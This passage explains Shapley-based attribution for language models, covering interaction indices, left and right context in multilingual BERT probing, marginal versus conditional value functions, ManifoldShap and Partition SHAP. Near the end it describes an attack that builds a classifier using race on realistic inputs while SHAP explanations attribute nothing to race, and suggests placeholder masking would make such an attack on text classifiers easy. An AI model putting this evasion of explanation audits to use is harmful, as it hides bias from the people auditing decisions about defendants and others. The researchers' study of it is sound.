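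They tested this by adding phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of simple reviews. In "The movie is good not gonna lie", the word "not" is next to "good" but doesn't negate it. The accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT on positive sentences fell from 100% to 85%. Accuracy was 99% and 96% with a comma before the added phrase, and almost perfect with the phrase at the start of the sentence. RoBERTa and StructBERT, two models with improved training, classified every positive sentence correctly in every version. The two weaker models therefore couple "not" and "good" strongly when the words are adjacent, regardless of their grammatical relation.

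### Measuring the interaction of a pair

In a text of more than two tokens, the interaction between i and j can depend on which other tokens are present. With a set S already revealed, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is how much more i adds to S if j is there too. A pairwise Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all sets S that contain neither token. The oldest version, usually called the Shapley interaction index, uses these weights:

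$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

*Faith-Shap* (2022) credits Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens with showing that this is the only index that meets a certain list of axioms. Efficiency is missing from the list, so the scores for single tokens and pairs need not add up to the output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes an alternative that does add up. It gives each single token its own effect and each pair

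$$\text{STII}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) writes it in a more general form for groups of any size. The result is the average interaction over all orders of revealing the tokens, measured each time just before the first member of the pair appears.

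The two indices can disagree. In "New York Times", the interaction between "New" and "York" is 0.3 without "Times" and −0.3 with it. The older index weights these equally and gives 0, although the two words interact in both cases. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 0.1, because it weights the −0.3 by only one third, the share of orders in which "Times" comes before both other words. The other two pairs each get −0.2. These three interactions and the words' own effects (0.1, 0.5 and 0) add up to 0.3, the output for the full text.

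An index also depends on how the software hides tokens. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, where each opening bracket has a matching closing one. The networks made no errors, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the networks used the nesting rule. The researchers then checked how highly each index ranked the interaction between matching brackets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. When they replaced hidden brackets with a vector of zeros, the older index scored 0.56 and the Shapley-Taylor index 0.58. When they used brackets of another type instead, both scores were almost perfect.

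The advantage did not carry over to ordinary language. Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa to judge whether English sentences are acceptable and tested whether words interacted most with the words they depend on grammatically. Both Shapley indices scored best with the vector of zeros, at about 0.74 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 and 0.71 with a padding token. Grammar is only one possible source of interactions, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the index is wrong.

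### Interactions between neighbouring words

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, measured which words interact most in the language models GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the tokens before it, while BERT predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The researchers took sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, cut them to 20 tokens, and estimated the interaction of token pairs by sampling.

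Their measure adapts the Shapley-Taylor index. The models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each pair of tokens has many interactions. The researchers combine these into a single size, which is never negative, and scale it by the size of the output for the unmasked text. A high value could therefore mean that both tokens are needed or that either is enough. The printed formula is hard to take literally because its terms for the full text would equal zero under their definition. Those terms presumably stand for average outputs with the named tokens hidden.

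In both GPT-2 and BERT, the interaction between two tokens fell steadily as the distance between them grew from one to six positions. It also fell as the pair moved further from the token the model was predicting. The decline was moderate, with plotted averages roughly between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-2 and between 0.21 and 0.28 for BERT, so tokens several places apart still interact a good deal.

Singhvi and colleagues then tested whether grammar affects how strongly words interact, beyond the effect of distance. They counted the grammatical links that separate two words in a parse of the sentence and compared only pairs with the same positions relative to each other and to the predicted token. In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted more in every comparison that was statistically significant. The correlation coefficients they plot are only between about −0.05 and −0.09, where −1 would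 be a perfect relationship, though the researchers call the correlation strong. In BERT, some coefficients were negative and others positive.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported the opposite result, with a stronger link to grammar in BERT than in GPT-2. That version used sentences of up to 50 tokens and a different printed weighting, but the researchers don't explain why the result changed. The coefficients are so small that relying on either ranking would be unwise.

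Singhvi and colleagues used a program to find multiword expressions, then compared token pairs inside them with average pairs at the same distances. Pairs inside an expression interacted more in both models. The interaction was strongest in expressions such as "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings, and weaker in those such as "near miss", where the words go together by habit but keep their meanings. Words in both kinds often occur together, so the researchers conclude that co-occurrence alone cannot explain the difference. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-2 showed the effect only at greater distances, so it is less certain for adjacent words in that model.

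The study is also limited because it reports correlations, covers only pairs, and uses two models far smaller than current ones. The researchers measured interactions in probabilities, and converting a model's raw scores to probabilities can create interactions that the raw scores lack. They didn't test the fact checker from the user study or any other classifier.

Still, the results suggest that coupling matters most between adjacent tokens, particularly if they form a phrase. The larger the interaction, the further each token's SHAP value lies from its own effect. In "New York", for example, much of the colour on each word may come from the interaction between them. But the interaction is the same size whichever word you start from, and SHAP splits it equally. Stronger interactions therefore make both words' scores less independent, without making the right-hand word more influential than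 the left.

### Left and right context in a probing study

A left-right difference can come from the language itself, if the words on one side of a token carry more useful information. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to measure this in 42 languages. They used probing, which means training a small classifier on a language model's internal representations to see what information they contain. In each of 247 tasks, the classifier predicted one grammatical feature of a target word, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday".

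The players were nine positions relative to the target word, from −4 to +4, with the target at 0 and the word before it at −1. Positions −4 and +4 also covered everything further out. The payoff was the classifier's accuracy when the words in some positions were masked, scaled so that the full sentence scored 100. Nine players form 512 subsets, few enough for the researchers to test every one in every task. The resulting values describe positions across many sentences, whereas the values in a heat map describe the words of one sentence.

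Acs and colleagues ran this for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each trained on about a hundred languages, and for a simpler network that takes characters as input.

| Model | Left context | Target word | Right context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 24.3 | 58.9 | 16.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 27.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Character network | 15.7 | 79.0 | 5.3 |

In both language models, the words before the target got about 45% more credit than the words after it. The left side got more credit in 172 of the 247 tasks. ("Left" means earlier in the sentence, even in languages written from right to left.) The models are not built to favor either direction, and versions with random weights showed no such difference, so Acs and colleagues attribute the difference to the languages.

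The exceptions mostly support this. In Hindi and Urdu, a noun's case depends on a short word after it, as if English put "to" and "from" after the noun. In both languages, the word directly after a proper noun got at least 65% of the credit for the noun's case. In Hindi, the proper noun itself got a negative value, so revealing it made the classifier slightly worse on average. For the case of Hindi adjectives, most of the credit went to the second word to the right, because the noun usually comes in between. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the credit also went mainly to the next word, usually the noun they describe.

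Arabic, Irish and German were unusual in a different way, because the word before a noun gave more information about its case than the noun did. These languages therefore fit the general tendency towards the left. In German that word is often an article, which may be the only sign of the case. Indo-European languages dominate the sample, so the average may not hold for languages in general.

### Redundancy between the two sides

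Acs and colleagues also masked only the two words on each side of the target. In multilingual BERT, masking the left pair reduced accuracy by 2.28% of its original value, and masking the right pair reduced it by 1.48%. Masking both pairs reduced it by 5.03%, which is 1.27 points more than the sum of the separate losses. XLM-RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with losses of 1.63% for the left pair, 1.01% for the right pair and 4.42% for both.

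The likely reason is redundancy. If the article before a noun and the adjective after it both reveal its gender, masking only one does little harm because the other is still visible. This corresponds to the game in which either token is enough. Part of the extra loss could also come from accuracy levelling off near its maximum.

Redundancy makes the two sides look more alike. If we treat the left and right pairs as two players and keep all the other words visible, restoring the left pair while the right pair is masked recovers 5.03 − 1.48 = 3.55 points, and restoring it after the right pair recovers 2.28. The left pair's Shapley value is the average of the two, about 2.9. The right pair recovers 2.75 points when restored first and 1.48 when restored second, for an average of about 2.1.

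| Measure | Left pair | Right pair | Left exceeds right by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when only this pair is masked | 2.28 | 1.48 | 54% |
| Shapley value | 2.9 | 2.1 | 38% |
| Gain when only this pair is restored | 3.55 | 2.75 | 29% |

The left side is ahead on every measure, but its relative lead depends on how the measure counts the 1.27 points that either side can supply. The leave-one-out effect credits them to neither side, the gain from restoring one pair credits them in full to both, and the Shapley value credits half to each. So when Acs and colleagues conclude that the left context is about 40% more relevant, their figure includes information that is also available on the right.

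They also state that adding two players to a coalition improves it by exactly the sum of the players' Shapley values. This holds only if the players don't interact, but their own masking results show that, on average, players do interact.

### Left context as a single player

The left share in this study is the sum of the values of four separate positions. Treating the whole left context as one player can give a different result. Suppose that two words to the left of a target and one word to the right each reveal its gender, and that any one of them is enough. With three separate players, each word gets 1/3, so the left side gets 2/3. If each side is one player instead, the left and right sides get 1/2 each, although the model and the sentence are the same.

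Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They require independence because they use a conditional value function. With a marginal value function, it is sufficient for the model to be such a sum.

Because each dividend is split equally, adding up token values and treating each side as one player both give each side half of an interaction between one left word and one right word. The two methods can differ only when a dividend involves at least three tokens from more than one group, as Au and colleagues also find for groups of features. If two of three tokens are on the left and one is on the right, the left side gets 2/3 of the dividend when we add up token values and 1/2 when each side is one player.

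Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed version, because it takes longer to compute and its totals generally differ from the Shapley values computed with the groups as players under the same value function. Their objection is reasonable when the question is about the groups. But a reader who adds up the colours on the left half of a sentence is using the summed version, and that total depends on how many pieces each side has.

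In the probing study, each side of the target word has four positions, so neither side gets an advantage from its number of players. But the target is one player, while its context is eight. If a feature is readable only when the target and two context words are all visible, the target gets 1/3 of the credit. It would get 1/2 if the whole context counted as one player. The target's share of 54% to 59% might therefore change if the players were left, target and right. Acs and colleagues already tested all eight subsets needed for that game, among the 512 they tested for each task.

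## Correlated inputs and the treatment of absent tokens

When two tokens interact in a model, each one's score depends on the other. Correlation between inputs can create a similar dependence even in a model that only adds its inputs, if the value function estimates the absent inputs from the present ones. This can turn a positive score negative, and it can also move most of the credit from an input the model uses to one it doesn't use.

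### Two ways to fill in absent inputs

Researchers developed most of this theory for tabular data, in which each input is a number or a yes-or-no answer. A model trained on such data usually has no placeholder for "unknown", so the software replaces each absent input with values from other cases and averages the outputs.

A marginal value function takes these values from all cases, without regard to the inputs that are present:

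$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here f is the model, x_S holds the known values of the features in S, and X with the subscript S̄ stands for the absent features of a randomly chosen case. A conditional value function uses only the cases that agree with x on every feature in S:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Both functions use the average output over the data as the baseline, so the SHAP values have the same total under both. If the inputs are independent, the individual values are also the same.

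An example with 100 recipes shows how correlation makes them differ. Of these recipes, 45 contain both "salt" and "pepper", 45 contain neither, 5 contain only "salt" and 5 contain only "pepper". A model outputs 1 if a recipe contains "salt" and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of "pepper". We want to explain its output for a recipe with both words.

| Words known to be present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
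|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "salt" | 1 | 1 |
| "pepper" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when "pepper" alone is known. The marginal column gives 0.5 because half of all recipes contain "salt". The conditional column gives 0.9 because 45 of the 50 recipes with "pepper" also contain "salt". The marginal SHAP values are 0.5 for "salt" and 0 for "pepper". The conditional values are 0.3 for "salt" and 0.2 for "pepper", so "pepper" gets two fifths of the credit even though the model never uses it.

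Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) analyse an example of this form in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They show that when the unused input is present, its conditional value is ½(p − ½), where p is the probability that the two inputs agree. If the inputs always agreed, each word would get 0.25, so the value for "pepper" could equal the value for "salt" but not exceed it.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that, in practice, Lundberg and Lee's method approximates its conditional value function with a marginal one. Two studies that both report SHAP values may therefore have computed different quantities. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi make this point more broadly in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Shapley's axioms determine how to divide a payoff, but not how to turn a model into a game.

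### Correlation in a linear model

A linear model with two inputs shows exactly how much credit moves. Let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$$

and let both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with correlation r between them. If we know only x₁, our best guess for x₂ is r·x₁, and the reverse also holds. The conditional value function is therefore:

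- v(none) = 0
- v(x₁ known) = b₁x₁ + b₂·r·x₁
- v(x₂ known) = b₂x₂ + b₁·r·x₂
- v(both known) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of its two contributions. If x₁ comes first, it adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁. If it comes second, it adds b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂, because x₂ has already given away part of its value. The average is

$$\phi_1 = b_1 x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2 x_1 - b_1 x_2)$$

and the same steps for x₂ give

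$$\phi_2 = b_2 x_2 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_1 x_2 - b_2 x_1)$$

Rozenfeld (2024) states both formulas in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. The marginal values are b₁x₁ and b₂x₂, because with marginal filling the best guess for an absent input is 0 whatever the other input is.

The second terms in the two formulas are equal and opposite, so whatever one input gains, the other loses. Each input gains credit for the information it carries about the other and loses credit for the information the other carries about it. The model has no interaction between the inputs, but the conditional game does. The value of knowing both inputs is the sum of the values of knowing each alone, minus r(b₂x₁ + b₁x₂), which can be positive or negative. SHAP splits this difference equally between the two inputs, as it does with any interaction.

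Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with three inputs, the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, and the case (1, 1, 1). With independent inputs, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3 under both value functions. Correlating x₂ with x₃ shifted credit from x₃ to x₂ in the conditional values. By the formula above, these values become 1, 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, so those for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The sampled estimates also converged more slowly when the correlation was stronger.

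In this simulation the credit becomes more even, but x₃ never gets less credit than x₂. The same is true of any linear model with two positively correlated inputs that have the same value in the case being explained. The gap between their conditional values is (1 − r) times the gap between their marginal values, so correlation shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it.

### Two reversals

A score can nevertheless change sign. Let b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −4, with r = 0.8 and both inputs equal to 1. The marginal values of x₁ and x₂ are +1 and −4. The conditional value of x₁ is 1 + 0.4 × (−4 − 1) = −1, and that of x₂ is −4 + 0.4 × (1 + 4) = −2. Both pairs sum to −3, the model's output.

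Raising x₁ always raises this model's output, but x₁ has a negative conditional value because a high x₁ suggests a high x₂, which lowers the output substantially. Learning x₁ first lowers the expected output from 0 to −2.2, while learning it second raises the expected output only from −3.2 to −3.

Credit can also move to the other side. Let b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so that the model uses only the left input, with r = 0.9, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.2.

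| | Left input | Right input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP value | −0.04 | 0.54 |

Changing the right input would not affect the output, but someone who saw only the conditional values would conclude that the right input produced it and that the left one hardly mattered. The right input gets so much credit because, given its value, the expected left input is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, more than twice the real one. Revealing the left input then lowers the expected output from 1.08 to 0.5.

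In this model, the unused input gets the larger score whenever the real x₁ lies between 0 and the value expected from x₂. For normal inputs with correlation r, the probability of this is arcsin(r)/π, which is 32% at r = 0.85 and approaches 50% as r approaches 1. Taufiq and colleagues tested the same model on 500 cases at r = 0.85, and the unused input had the larger conditional value in just over 30% of them. Sign changes are less common. At r = 0.9, the used input's score has the wrong sign in about 10% of cases.

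These examples illustrate a mechanism using continuous, symmetrically distributed numbers. They aren't data about tokens, which are discrete and usually rare. The formula works the same way in both directions, so if the model used only the right input, conditional values would move credit to the left one.

### Near-duplicate inputs

Marginal values can put the credit on opposite sides too, when two models that make almost the same predictions use different inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.999, as two measurements of the same thing might. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. On ordinary data their outputs typically differ by only about 0.04, so a test set would hardly distinguish them. For a case with x₁ = 1.00 and x₂ = 1.02, the SHAP values are:

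| Model | Output | Marginal: left, right | Conditional: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 1.00 | 1.00, 0 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| Uses x₂ | 1.02 | 0, 1.02 | 0.50, 0.52 |

The marginal values describe each model correctly, and the models would disagree about an unusual case such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. But chance in training may determine which of the two inputs a model uses. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, which fits linear models with as few inputs as possible, tends to pick a few from each group of correlated inputs. A slightly different training sample could lead it to pick the other input, which would then get all the credit, although the predictions would barely change.

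Conditional values avoid this instability by dividing the credit almost equally. But they do this for both models, so we can no longer tell from them which input a model uses.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they measure an input's importance across a whole population. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with a simpler measure called LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), the accuracy lost by predicting without one input. Their Shapley values are also based on accuracy, so they describe an input's overall importance and do not explain a single prediction.

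Correlation between inputs obscures how strongly an outcome depends on one of them, an effect called "correlation distortion". In a linear model, an input's LOCO is its squared weight multiplied by the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9, LOCO is only 19% of the squared weight.

Verdinelli and Wasserman work through four cases with d inputs, in which they want to know the importance of the first:

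| Which inputs affect the outcome | Relation between inputs | LOCO of first input | Shapley value of first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Independent | Its squared weight | Its squared weight |
| Only the first | Identical | 0 | Its squared weight divided by d |
| All except the first | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except the first | Identical | 0 | Can be large |

When inputs are identical, an important input can look trivial, and an input that is not in the formula for the outcome can look important. Other statisticians had recommended Shapley values for correlated data because two interchangeable inputs get the same positive Shapley value, whereas LOCO gives both zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the two methods differ in this way, but doubt that dividing the importance between the inputs solves the problem.

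They also devised versions of LOCO that remove the effect of correlation, but call the result "a Faustian bargain". These versions are harder to estimate without bias, particularly if they depend on combinations of inputs that the data rarely contain. They recommend a slightly modified LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice. Their results show that averaging over subsets does not solve the problem of correlation, though they do not show that one value function is right for explaining single predictions.

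### The case for marginal values

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum gave the main argument for marginal values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Rozenfeld and Taufiq et al. also set it out. The argument distinguishes features of the world from the numbers entered into a model. A person's age and income are related in the world, but typing a different age into a form doesn't change the number in the income box. To find out what an entry contributes, we should therefore set it to its value and leave the distribution of the other entries unchanged, as a marginal value function does.

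In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, this is do(X_S = x_S), the result of setting the inputs. A conditional value function instead gives the result of observing them. Observing an input also changes what we should expect of the absent inputs, so a conditional value mixes the input's effect with the information it provides about the others.

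Sundararajan and Najmi support marginal values with a stricter version of the dummy axiom. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a feature must get zero if changing its value never changes the model's output. The conditional value of "pepper" breaks this rule but not Shapley's own axiom, which is about the game's payoffs. In the conditional game, "pepper" raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, so it isn't a dummy player.

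Rozenfeld takes the causal argument further. He shows that with two inputs, a conditional SHAP value is the average of two causal explanations, one in which the first input causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. In the example where the model uses only the left input, these are:

| Assumption | Left input | Right input |
|---|---|---|
| Left causes right | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right causes left | −0.58 | 1.08 |
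| Average (conditional SHAP values) | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The −0.04 is halfway between two contradictory explanations and correct under neither. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach infers causation from correlation and that nobody should use it with correlated features.

This conclusion is too strong if the scores are meant to describe information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses conditional values and cites a description of them as measuring how a model depends on the information in a feature, rather than the feature's place in the formula. On that reading, a score of 0.54 for the right input is acceptable, because learning x₂ changes what we should expect the model to output. Rozenfeld's objection still applies when people read a conditional value as an effect, as those who look at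 heat maps usually do.

### The case for conditional values

Marginal filling creates inputs that could not exist. Rozenfeld prefers marginal values but gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If the software draws the two separately, some inputs will describe licensed drivers younger than 16.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independent features can give "very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method of estimating SHAP values by regression, to allow for dependence, and report that their version comes closer to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean conditional, so the comparison assumes that conditional values are the right ones, which is disputed. For a linear model, the marginal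 value b₁x₁ is exactly what the first input adds to the output.

The problem of impossible inputs is harder to dismiss. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on such inputs, and testing it on real cases doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere. Christopher Frye, Damien de Mijolla and colleagues called for explanations that stay on the "data manifold", the region where real cases lie, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020).

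Taufiq and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that outputs x₁ on realistic inputs and adds 5x₂ on unrealistic ones. It makes no errors on test data, where x₂ has no influence, but x₂ still got the larger marginal value in more than half of the 500 cases.

Someone could exploit this to hide a bias. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that scores real people by race alone but whose SHAP values attribute nothing to race. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack with records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their model used only race for realistic records and two invented columns for unrealistic ones. Those columns had the highest marginal value for more defendants than race did.

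Conditional values failed the same test for a different reason. The researchers had made the invented columns correlate with race, so conditional values gave them credit even though the model did not use them on realistic records.

Rozenfeld replies that sparse data and poor extrapolation are practical problems that we can often at least partly fix, whereas conditional values are flawed in principle. This is fair when a model merely behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs, but less convincing when someone has designed the model to behave differently on them. Marginal values then accurately describe the function as a whole, but a defendant wants to know how the model treats real people.

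### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values are right in general. Marginal values credit only the inputs the model uses, which makes them "true to the model", while conditional values are "true to the data" because they spread credit over all inputs that carry the same information.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference using health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The marginal value of BMI was zero. When they included BMI in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the scores of the four real inputs generally shrank. Conditional values therefore also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. They see a benefit in this because credit for an excluded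 feature such as race could reveal that a model uses it indirectly.

They then tested both kinds of SHAP value on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether applicants would fail to repay a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by these values and replaced up to ten, one after another, each with its average across all applicants. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values.

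This result was almost certain in advance. The model was linear in the log-odds, so replacing a feature with its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal value. The test confirms that marginal values predict the effect of editing one entry, but it doesn't show that applicants could change one circumstance without changing others.

The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at each point in the list. The lasso had picked only some genes from each correlated group, and conditional values also gave credit to the others.

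Changing the model worked about as well as changing the value function. Chen and colleagues also found more of the genes with marginal values from an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, than with those from the lasso. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The distinction between marginal and conditional values is useful for reading text explanations. Jacovi and colleagues asked the participants in their user study how important a word was to the model. By Chen and colleagues' standard, that question calls for marginal values, which they recommend for most uses of explainable AI. However, many researchers still define SHAP with conditional values, including Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*.

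### Restricting marginal values to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had co-written Janzing's paper, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr]$$

where Z is a set of realistic inputs, for example the region of highest density that contains 99.9% of the data. The software draws absent values without regard to the present ones, as for a marginal value, then discards any combination outside Z and draws again.

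On the model that adds 5x₂ for unrealistic inputs, ManifoldShap gave x₂ the larger score in about 10% of cases, compared with more than half for marginal values. But on an untampered model that outputs x₁, ManifoldShap wrongly favoured x₂ in 4% of cases, whereas marginal values never do.

Taufiq and colleagues also varied the correlation between the two inputs of a model that outputs x₁. With independent inputs, the conditional values of x₂ were close to the correct value of 0. As the correlation increased, the conditional values spread further from 0, while the ManifoldShap values stayed much closer. But at a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional method. The realistic region had become a thin strip, so once one input was fixed, the other could take almost no acceptable values except those the first would predict.

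The researchers measured errors against the marginal values of the untampered model, so any credit given for correlation counted as a mistake. Someone who wanted explanations true to the data would judge the same results differently.

ManifoldShap would probably help least with tight phrases such as "New Zealand", where this dispute matters most for text. Very few words can plausibly come before "Zealand", so a filter for realistic text would reject nearly everything except "New". The restricted values for such a phrase would be almost the same as conditional ones.

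### Filling gaps with likely words

With text, marginal filling would mean replacing hidden words with words from unrelated sentences. Common text software instead puts the same placeholder into every gap. This also counts as marginal filling, because the visible words don't affect what goes into the gap.

Conditional filling would mean using a language model to find likely words for the gap, trying many of them, and averaging the classifier's outputs. In the "New York" example, the outputs with placeholders were 0.1 for "New" alone, 0.5 for "York" alone and 0.9 for both. Suppose the language model fills the gap before "York" with "New" 80% of the time, and the gap after "New" with "York" 20% of the time. Suppose also that any other word has the same effect as a placeholder, and that the average output with both words hidden is still 0.

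Then v(York) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and v(New) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

| Filling | v(New) | v(York) | SHAP value of "New" | SHAP value of "York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Likely words | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The right-hand word, "York", has gained 0.08 although the classifier is the same. In a two-token text, the difference between the SHAP values always equals the difference between the scores each token produces alone. "York" gains because it predicts "New" better than "New" predicts "York".

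A correlation coefficient is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this asymmetry. Phrases such as "New Zealand" and "ice hockey", which scored highly in the user study's search for chunks, probably resemble "New York" in this respect. In "Nobel Prize", by contrast, the first word is the better predictor, so conditional filling would tend to favour the left.

Conditional filling can also reproduce the reversal in which the used input loses nearly all its credit. A hypothetical flood-warning model uses only the first word of a two-word text. It outputs 1 for "heavy", 0.4 for "light" and 0 for anything else. Most texts start with some other word, so the average output is practically 0. In these texts, "rain" follows only "heavy" or "light", and it follows "heavy" five times as often as it follows "light".

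For the text "light rain", the model's expected output given only "rain" is 0.9. The conditional SHAP value of "light" is the average of 0.4 and −0.5, or −0.05, and that of "rain" is 0.45. With a placeholder that scores 0, the values would be 0.4 for "light" and 0 for "rain". A heat map made by filling in absent tokens with likely words would highlight "rain" even though the model doesn't use it, because "rain" usually follows a word other than "light".

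There is also a practical difficulty, because the scores would depend on both the classifier and the language model that fills the gaps. If the language model underestimated how often "light" precedes "rain", the error would look like a property of the classifier in the heat map. For tabular data, Frye and colleagues avoid sampling by training a second model to estimate the average output directly from an incomplete input. Taufiq and colleagues consider this harder than training the model being explained.

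### Why masked text is unlike training text

Placeholders avoid these problems but again produce impossible inputs. The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to each possible number of visible tokens, so on average half of the other tokens are hidden when it measures a token's contribution. A classifier trained on complete sentences then has to score texts with about half their words blanked out, and its accuracy on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that these scores are meaningful.

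In Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket experiments, replacing hidden brackets with zeros reduced the interaction scores almost to chance, which suggests that the damage can be severe. But zeros gave their best results with English sentences, so the damage isn't inevitable.

Placeholders would also make it easy to carry out an attack like Slack's on a text classifier. The attack on the defendants' records needed a trained detector to recognise unrealistic cases, but a text full of placeholders can be recognised without one. A developer could make a classifier rely on one set of words in complete sentences and another set whenever a placeholder appears.

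Some models may also partly fill in absent tokens themselves. BERT was trained largely to predict hidden words, so its internal representation of a blank before "York" may already resemble that of "New". The output for "York" alone would then be closer to the output for "New York", and "York" would get credit for predicting its neighbour, as it does with conditional filling. The value function would still be marginal in form, but correlations in the training text would affect the scores through the model.

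## How text software groups and masks tokens

The scores in a heat map also depend on how the software calculates them. The shap package, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, uses Partition SHAP by default for text and images rather than computing plain Shapley values, according to *Partition explainer*, a notebook in its documentation. Another Python library, ferret, has the same default. Partition SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree and divides the credit branch by branch, so a token's score depends partly on which neighbour the program pairs it with, even if the model and the value function stay the same.

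### A tree of adjacent tokens

The program starts with single tokens and repeatedly joins two neighbouring groups until one group covers the whole text. A programmer's debugging notes on the package, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, show the tree for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The first pairs are "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". Larger groups then form on each side of the exclamation mark, and the two sides join near the end.

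The tree here follows the punctuation but not the phrases. The program pairs "No" with "have", although "No" belongs with "taste". Another programmer, e0hyl, printed the tree for "Hello, world! My name is Yiling He." The first pairs are "Hello world", "My name" and "is Yiling", so the two parts of the name never form a group of their own. "My name" joins "Hello world" before it joins the rest of its sentence, perhaps because the tokenizer here produced no tokens for punctuation.

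In both trees the program pairs words from the left. If this is the usual pattern, whether "New" and "York" become a pair depends on whether an even or odd number of tokens comes before them.

### Owen values and nested groups

A plain Shapley value uses every order in which the tokens can be revealed. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, puts the players (here, the tokens) into groups and uses only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. Eyal Winter extended this in 1989 to groups within groups. If every group splits in two, the only choice at each split is which half comes first, so eleven tokens have 1,024 permitted orders instead of about 40 million.

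At each fork, the program calculates the credit of one branch L, given the other branch R and a set C of tokens that are already visible:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C \cup L) - v(C)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C \cup L \cup R) - v(C \cup R)]$$

It then opens L and repeats the calculation inside it, once with only C visible and once with R visible too.

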